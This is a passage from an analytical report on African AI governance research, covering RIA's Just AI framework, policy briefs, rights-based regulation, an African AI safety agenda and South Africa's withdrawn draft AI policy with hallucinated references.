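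RIA has applied the framework to the national AI strategies of Kenya, Egypt, Mauritius and Zambia. In *Decoding Zambia’s National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, Nyakundi and Chetty (2025) used four of the nine inquiries: structural inequality, human rights, sustainability and democratic governance. They approved of Zambia's plan for a National AI Council and technical groups for each sector, which would clarify who was responsible for what. But they found that the government had consulted many organisations without meaningfully including marginalised people. They also wanted the strategy to connect its environmental goals with job losses and with how farming and mining communities would share in the benefits.

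These criticisms are sensible, but they would apply to most governments' AI strategies. The analysis does not score Zambia or specify how much participation would have been enough, so readers who learn what Zambia overlooked still cannot easily tell whether its strategy is more just than Kenya's.

### What the policy briefs recommend

RIA's briefs are more specific about remedies, though they rely mainly on existing research. In *Leveraging economic policy for equitable and just AI in Africa*, Makumbirofa (2025) argues that without better economic policy, AI could disrupt jobs, weaken competition, erode the tax base and deepen inequality. She recommends taxing digital platforms, auditing algorithms, agreeing on common regional standards, offering incentives for inclusive design and involving affected groups in oversight. The brief builds on an earlier synthesis, AI4D's *Navigating the Intersection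 of Artificial Intelligence and Economic Development in Africa* (2024), which also covered trade, liability and intellectual property.

RIA's evidence on tax is mixed. Its UN submission estimates that profit-shifting by digital platforms costs developing countries over $500 billion a year. Common estimates of the worldwide cost for all multinational companies are about that high, so the figure is almost certainly too high for platforms alone. RIA's case against taxing users is more convincing. Uganda charged people a daily fee to use social media, which reduced internet use and ultimately lowered tax revenue. A tax on platforms' profits would avoid charging poor users directly, although companies might pass on some of the cost.

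Hlengiwe Dube, a Just AI fellow, wrote the two briefs that RIA published in August 2026. In *Governing AI-enabled surveillance in Africa*, Dube (2026) finds weaknesses in oversight by courts, parliaments, data protection authorities, independent technical auditors, civil society and regional bodies, and in redress for victims. She argues that a judge who authorises surveillance should consider the accuracy and bias of the software as well as the grounds for suspecting someone. This would matter if the police began to search the photographs in the ID database, because a false match could make an innocent person a suspect.

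Dube also contends that governments have spent billions on surveillance without demonstrable benefits to public safety. The spending is well documented. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* reports that at least 11 African governments have spent over $2 billion on Chinese-built systems. The effect on crime is harder to establish. Dube cites many researchers who see no significant reduction, but this could partly reflect a lack of good studies. Even so, it is reasonable to expect governments to produce evidence before they spend so much on tools they could turn against their critics.

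In this brief, Dube links data justice to people's "reasonable control over their own information". This is close to ordinary data protection and much narrower than the collective and economic rights Gillwald proposed, so RIA doesn't use the term entirely consistently.

The other brief concerns who gets to build these systems. *Procurement as a justice failure* (Dube, 2026) argues that governments and large companies favour large suppliers with long track records and the staff to handle heavy compliance checks, advantages that most small African firms lack. Buyers also bundle many services into one contract, and some use opaque algorithms to help choose the winner. Dube wants reforms to change who bears the risks, who benefits and whose knowledge counts in a purchase.

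A tender for the ID system might require bidders to have built one for another country, which would exclude almost every local firm. Some caution makes sense, though, when a supplier will hold everyone's fingerprints, which people cannot change after a leak. A reasonable compromise would be to split the contract, with an experienced company securing the database and local firms handling enrolment, language support and repairs. Dube's case would be stronger with figures on how many contracts small firms lose because of these rules and how local suppliers perform when they win.

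### What the 2026 conference added

RIA held its second Just AI conference in Johannesburg on 30–31 March 2026, with one day for research and one for policy. RIA's *New conference proceedings* describes 18 papers that apply the framework to subjects including biometrics, health data, policing and labour.

Language data raises the same problem as the ID supplier's profits. Companies pay people small sums to contribute speech or text in African languages, then train models that the contributors don't own and may never use. Research ICT Africa's *What does Just AI look like in practice?* describes how Melissa Omino and colleagues examined a proposed Kenyan language collection in which communities would hold rights and share the benefits, and which public money would help sustain. The researchers had not settled how to protect such a collection for decades from private companies and changes of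 government.

Another discussion concerned credit scoring, where an algorithm that learns from past loans may continue to reject rural women because banks have historically lent them little. Jonas Kgomo looked at harms that emerge slowly, such as a misdiagnosis that a patient discovers 20 years later, and proposed a clause to provide redress once people could observe the harm.

Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026) describes some methods that are unusual for AI research. One paper drew lessons for governing AI from how community savings associations manage trust and make decisions together. In another, local people checked AI-generated maps and corrected their biases. The mapping work is the easiest to verify, since anyone can compare a map with the area it shows. Most of the other contributions that RIA describes are proposals or case studies, so they show how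 researchers can use the framework but not whether it leads to better systems.

RIA says the papers demonstrate the framework's usefulness across many fields. But its call for abstracts required every submission to address at least one of four themes drawn from the framework, so researchers who found the framework unhelpful had little reason to apply.

### Can the framework settle a hard choice?

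The ministry buying the ID system might receive two offers. A foreign company would provide accurate face matching cheaply and quickly, but would process the data abroad. A local group would keep the data in the country, but at twice the price and with a two-year delay.

The inquiries lead to different answers. Economic justice favours the local offer, and data justice probably does too. Structural inequality may favour the foreign one, if it would bring pensions to poor villages two years sooner. Sustainability might count against a local data centre, which would need scarce power and water. Loise Ochanda raised this concern about Kenya's AI plans at the conference. Putting human rights first doesn't settle the choice, because privacy and social security are both human rights.

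Research ICT Africa (RIA) tends to deny that countries face this choice. In *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI*, it argues that Africa can both take part in the global AI economy and protect its sovereignty. It proposes regional centres that would rent out AI chips, and communal trusts to manage data. These could eventually make the local offer cheaper, but a ministry that must pay pensions this year can't use a centre that hasn't been built yet.

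Participants in the conference's policy sessions acknowledged more openly that governments must balance innovation, growth, rights and social justice. But they also described building domestic AI capabilities as a form of justice in itself. That favours local systems from the start, even though a cheaper foreign system might reach more poor people, which is also a matter of justice.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial solution. The ministry could run a foreign model on its own servers, keeping the data in the country without paying to develop a model from scratch. RIA recognises how capable these models have become, but fears they could enable "digital colonialism" and accuses some companies of using open licences to obtain unpaid local labour. These concerns justify reading the licence carefully, but not rejecting a free model that works.

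The framework's nine questions can be useful even if they don't automatically produce a decision. Ethics reviews and environmental assessments rarely do, but they can still force officials to notice harms they would prefer to ignore. The framework would be more useful with a few minimum standards, such as a rule that nobody may lose a pension because a scan failed. RIA could also publish a case in which two of the questions conflict, and explain which should prevail and why.

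Someone also has to make the final decision. Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Kpakpo Brown, one of four fellows who drew lessons from the conference for Southern African policymakers, asked which institutions have the "authority, expertise, and political capacity" to put justice into practice. If the ministry that wants the ID system also answers the nine questions, it can probably find answers that suit it.

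RIA presents the framework as unfinished. Its *Africa Just AI Lab* describes a project, begun in October 2025, to refine it by analysing national strategies and holding workshops with governments, companies, civil society and researchers. RIA wants these groups to help develop the framework, starting in Southern Africa, and to turn general principles into policies that suit local conditions.

Workshops can show which questions officials find confusing or impractical, but they are less likely to show whether the framework changes what governments do, since people can praise the questions and then buy the same system. A better trial would have several teams separately use the framework to review the same ID tender, then compare their conclusions. RIA could then follow the purchase and check whether the ministry changed the contract and whether fewer farm workers lost their pensions.

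## What regulation do they recommend, and have governments followed it?

Both RIA and GCG want governments to regulate AI through legal rights rather than voluntary ethical principles. GCG staff have helped to draft several African AI policies, but it is hard to find provisions that exist because of their advice. South Africa, where both organisations are based, still has no national AI policy.

### Why rights rather than ethics?

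A company that breaks its own ethics code risks bad publicity. If it breaks a law, a regulator may be able to fine it, and a court can order it to stop and compensate the people it harmed.

Adams's 2022 brief for the Africa Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Berlin, describes a case where this mattered. In 2012, South Africa's social security agency hired Cash Paymaster Services to pay grants through a digital ID system. About 18 million people receive these grants. The company's parent, Net1, used recipients' data to target them with predatory loans and took repayments directly from their grants, which left some with almost nothing.

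South Africans have a constitutional right to social security, so campaigners could go to court, whereas an ethics code would have relied on Net1 to restrain itself. In 2017 the Constitutional Court ordered that recipients' data stay private and be used only to pay grants. The court also let Net1 continue for another year under a contract it had ruled invalid in 2013, because the state agency had no replacement ready. Legal rights gave people a remedy, but it was slow and depended on a poorly run agency.

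African human rights law also protects groups, while most human rights treaties concentrate on individuals. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which nearly every member of the African Union has ratified, gives "peoples" rights to development, to their natural wealth and to a satisfactory environment. The Charter could support some of RIA's claims about data justice, such as a community's claim to share the profits from AI trained on its language.

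Enforcing these collective rights is difficult. The African Commission, which oversees the Charter, found that Kenya had violated the rights of the Endorois people by evicting them to create a game reserve. The African Union endorsed the decision in 2010, but Kenya has carried out little of it.

Adams also considered the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, a useful starting point because it sets stricter requirements for riskier systems. But she warned that rights-based rules often focus on privacy and free expression and neglect social and economic rights. Sorting AI by risk could also miss gradual harms, such as the loss of local knowledge or poor conditions for people who label data. She therefore recommended investment in infrastructure and skills, regional cooperation on taxing foreign platforms, and dividends for communities whose data developers use.

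In its 2026 submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the African Observatory on Responsible AI asked for "redlines grounded in human rights", ideally in a global convention. It also wanted enforceable minimum standards and a global system of redress. But it opposed "granular, prescriptive rules" and preferred to strengthen existing African bodies rather than create new regional instruments.

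These positions are compatible if governments agree on a few binding prohibitions and settle the details themselves. But the Observatory does not list the prohibitions, and choosing them is the hardest part. A ban on "harmful AI" would constrain almost nobody, unlike a ban on live facial recognition by police, which would affect several African governments.

Human rights law also binds states more directly than companies. The Observatory cites an inquiry into racial discrimination by South African medical schemes to argue that rules aimed mainly at the state can fail to address corporate power. To protect people from a company like Net1, a government has to turn its duty to protect rights into specific duties for businesses.

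### How much can existing law do?

Researchers funded by IDRC's grant to RIA for the Observatory examined how far African countries could govern AI with existing laws. They began with UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which sets out values, principles and actions for governments. For example, governments should assess the ethical impact of AI in public services and ensure that a person or organisation remains legally accountable for it. The Recommendation is voluntary, but UNESCO intends it to shape national law.

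The team used the recommendation's policy areas as a checklist and searched laws, policies and government websites in 12 countries, mostly for documents from 2018 to 2023. Ten of the countries were in Southern and Eastern Africa, where the team's research partners worked, and Benin and Egypt were added to include West and North Africa. Many of the most useful rules the team found do not mention AI.

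| Existing rule | What it does | How it might apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana's electronic transactions law | Holds people responsible for messages from their automated systems, unless the system malfunctioned | A shop might have to honour an offer its chatbot made |
| Zambia's data protection law | Restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone and gives people a right to human intervention | A person could challenge an automatic loan refusal |
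| South Africa's administrative justice law | Entitles people to written reasons when official action harms their rights | An agency would have to explain why it stopped a grant |
| South Africa's code on air pollution models | Sets out approved models and requires enough information for officials to check the results | Regulators could require similar evidence about AI models |

The researchers argue that treating AI as wholly exceptional can lead governments to duplicate regulators, depend more on consultants and ignore what other sectors have learned. Banks, for example, already manage the risks of financial models. In Namibia, communities manage wildlife reserves through committees and share the benefits. Similar committees could negotiate with technology companies over a community's data.

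Existing law also has gaps. Restrictions on automated decisions usually cover only personal data and decisions that a machine makes alone. The code of conduct for South Africa's credit bureaus suggests that the bureaus provide neither credit decisions nor the basis for them. If a bank also says its staff made the decision, an applicant may struggle to hold anyone responsible for a biased score.

The study is a good guide to what the laws say. But the team excluded court rulings and evidence of implementation, so the study cannot show how well any of these rules would protect people.

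Supporters of new AI rules agree with much of this. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) want strong legal safeguards against AI harms, with data protection, consumer and competition laws as a foundation. Both they and the twelve-country team want human oversight and public participation. The two groups differ mainly on how much AI needs its own institutions. The twelve-country team would examine existing powers before deciding, while Segun and colleagues want a dedicated safety institute.

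Starting with existing law makes sense for most African governments because regulators can use it immediately and have few staff to spare. New rules are easier to justify where existing law offers little help, such as in testing powerful general-purpose models for dangerous abilities.

### The African agenda for AI safety

The safety agenda has 25 authors, including researchers from GCG, RIA and the HSRC, and one from IDRC. They define AI safety broadly, as protection against significant threats to people and the environment. They do not rank the risks, but sort them into three groups taken from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*:

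- **Malicious use** includes surveillance of opponents, election disinformation, fraud, abuse of women and girls, and the use of AI by armed groups.
- **Malfunction** includes errors and bias in systems that developers trained mainly on Western data.
- **Systemic risks** include job losses and environmental damage.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Segun and colleagues cite a documented case of misuse, OpenAI's ban on accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. They also cite 840 million "cyber threats" in Kenya in three months, but totals like this usually include huge numbers of automated probes, so they are weak evidence about AI.

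Their more distinctive argument is that Kenya and Ghana have tried to attract call centres and other outsourced office work, but AI could replace many of those jobs before the countries become rich.

The paper says little about advanced AI escaping human control, a central concern of many safety researchers elsewhere. Its section on "loss of control" is mostly about drones, weapons and extremist groups. African governments have more immediate experience of those problems, but the omission weakens an agenda meant to influence the global debate on the most advanced models.

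Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

- base AI governance on human rights, especially those of the most vulnerable people
- create an African AI Safety Institute to test models and study risks
- teach the public about AI
- build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

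The institute would fill a gap. The authors used data from the first Global Index and found evidence of work on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. But Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and the authors do not estimate the cost of giving the institute enough computing power to test advanced models.

The early warning system would monitor social media, messaging and radio, so a government could use it to find critics as well as false stories. Sending its warnings to journalists and community groups, as proposed, would help, but the proposal does not specify who would control the system or what it could collect.

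The paper proposed a continental testing institute, but the institution that followed is a smaller university partnership. The Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town run the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with a multi-year AI4D grant. Adams and Jonathan Shock, who both co-wrote the paper, lead the hub. In one of its main projects, it works with community organisations to record and classify AI harms to women and girls. It also plans technical safety research and training.

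### Would strict rules deter investment or go unenforced?

Adams accepts part of the objection about investment. She notes that small African companies may be unable to afford the security that the EU's data protection law requires, which could shut them out of European markets. Equally strict rules at home could cause similar problems.

She also describes the pressure on governments to welcome large investors. Amazon's development in Cape Town faced opposition because it was on contested indigenous land, but it promised 8,000 direct jobs in a country with very high unemployment.

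The African Observatory on Responsible AI recommends making countries' rules compatible, so that a company can expand across borders without starting again in each country. It also supports sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The twelve-country team is more cautious, warning that sandboxes can bring regulators and companies too close together unless other groups take part and the rules require openness.

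These measures could reduce the cost of regulation, but none of the researchers measures how AI rules affect investment in Africa. Putting the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, as the EU does, would spare many start-ups from those duties. But even a small start-up should face strict rules if its system decides who receives a pension.

Weak enforcement is a more serious objection. Segun and colleagues acknowledge that many African countries have data protection laws but struggle to enforce them. The Observatory says governance projects repeatedly start from nothing, run out of money and collapse. It recommends funding and connecting existing institutions, including national human rights bodies. The twelve-country team adds that competition authorities in some countries may have more resources to deal with privacy than data protection authorities do.

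Some evidence suggests this can work. Adams describes how the South African Human Rights Commission persuaded Twitter to provide information about an account that posted racist abuse, then took the case to the country's Equality Court. But persuading Twitter required long discussions. Poor enforcement is also a weak argument for voluntary ethics, because a government that cannot enforce its laws is unlikely to hold companies to their promises.

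### Have governments followed the advice?

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, published in 2024, is the strongest evidence of their influence on governments. Adams was one of its two lead drafters, so she almost certainly affected the text, but it is hard to tell which provisions came from her rather than from her co-drafter, officials or member states.

One of the strategy's 15 areas for action calls for technical safety standards, flexible regulation of advanced AI, an annual safety conference and a group of experts on peace and security. The African Union has since appointed an advisory group on peace and security. But the strategy does not bind member states, and Segun and colleagues caution that its success depends on governments turning it into enforceable rules.

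The Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) reports that Nigeria's communications minister appointed Fola Adeleke, a member of GCG's staff, to the committee that developed the country's AI strategy, released as a draft in August 2024. The appointment shows that he had access to the process, but not what he changed. His role also creates a conflict of interest, because GCG later cited the strategy as a reason for Nigeria's high score in the Global Index. There is no sign that GCG favoured Nigeria, but it should disclose Adeleke's role alongside the score.

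The evidence of influence on a policy document is slightly better in Kenya. GCG says the country's draft 2025–2030 AI strategy used Global Index data to support its governance proposals. Officials evidently found the data useful, though they might have made the same proposals without it.

The Observatory's nine UNESCO readiness assessments gave it unusually direct access to governments. By GCG's first annual report, the team had finished four, and those for Kenya and South Africa were public. Comparing the assessments' recommendations with later laws and budgets would test their influence.

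GCG instead presents citations of the Global Index in all nine assessments as evidence of the index's impact. The Observatory led those assessments, so GCG is largely citing its own work. Some of the nine reports must also have been unfinished when GCG counted them.

The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network has had a less visible effect. It grew out of a German-funded training programme in 2021 and includes officials from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda, Indonesia and India. GCG has been its secretariat since 2025. Members discussed infrastructure, regulation and safety at a private meeting during India's AI summit in February 2026, and the network later published a discussion document. Such meetings can help officials avoid each other's mistakes, but GCG does not identify in its accounts any law or policy that changed as a result.

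Adams and Adeleke have also advised the African Commission on its study of AI and human rights. The study could eventually matter more than some of the national strategies, because the Commission interprets the African Charter and could explain how the Charter's collective rights apply to AI.

### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa's government published a National AI Policy Framework in 2024 as a step towards a full policy or an AI law. RIA researchers Timcke, Schroeder and Haller argued in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* that the framework needed clearer plans for implementation and for fitting AI policy into the rest of government.

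GCG had a more direct role in a related working group on a National AI Strategy, set up by the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a public research body. Adams, Adeleke and their colleague Mark Gaffley joined the group, and Adeleke chaired its work on trust and regulation. The group's exact contribution to the later policy is unclear, and nothing connects GCG's staff to the errors that brought the policy down.

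The government planned to regulate AI through existing sector regulators rather than create a single new one, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). The twelve-country team recommended something similar, but this approach is also common elsewhere, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the team influenced the government.

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the draft policy on 10 April 2026 and invited comments until 10 June. The news site News24 then found that several academic journals in the references did not exist. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes the false references to AI hallucinations, in which a model invents plausible information.

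Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He acknowledged that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June. Malatsi later admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, 2026).

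The false references make it hard to trust the research behind the policy's proposals, though the proposals could still be good. Neither the department nor Cabinet caught the references before publication, even though the policy was supposed to promote the responsible use of AI, which illustrates the limits of voluntary principles.

The redraft is now months late. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that it was due to go to Cabinet by March 2027, the end of the government's financial year. The public will see it only after Cabinet approves it for comment. Having to repeat the drafting and approval explains much of the wait, but not why the government missed its earlier target for the new version.

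Neither RIA nor GCG appears to have published a response to the 2026 draft, which was open for comment for only 16 days before Malatsi withdrew it. They can propose specific wording in the next comment period, and anyone could then compare it with the final policy. Meanwhile, South Africans still have rights under data protection and administrative law.
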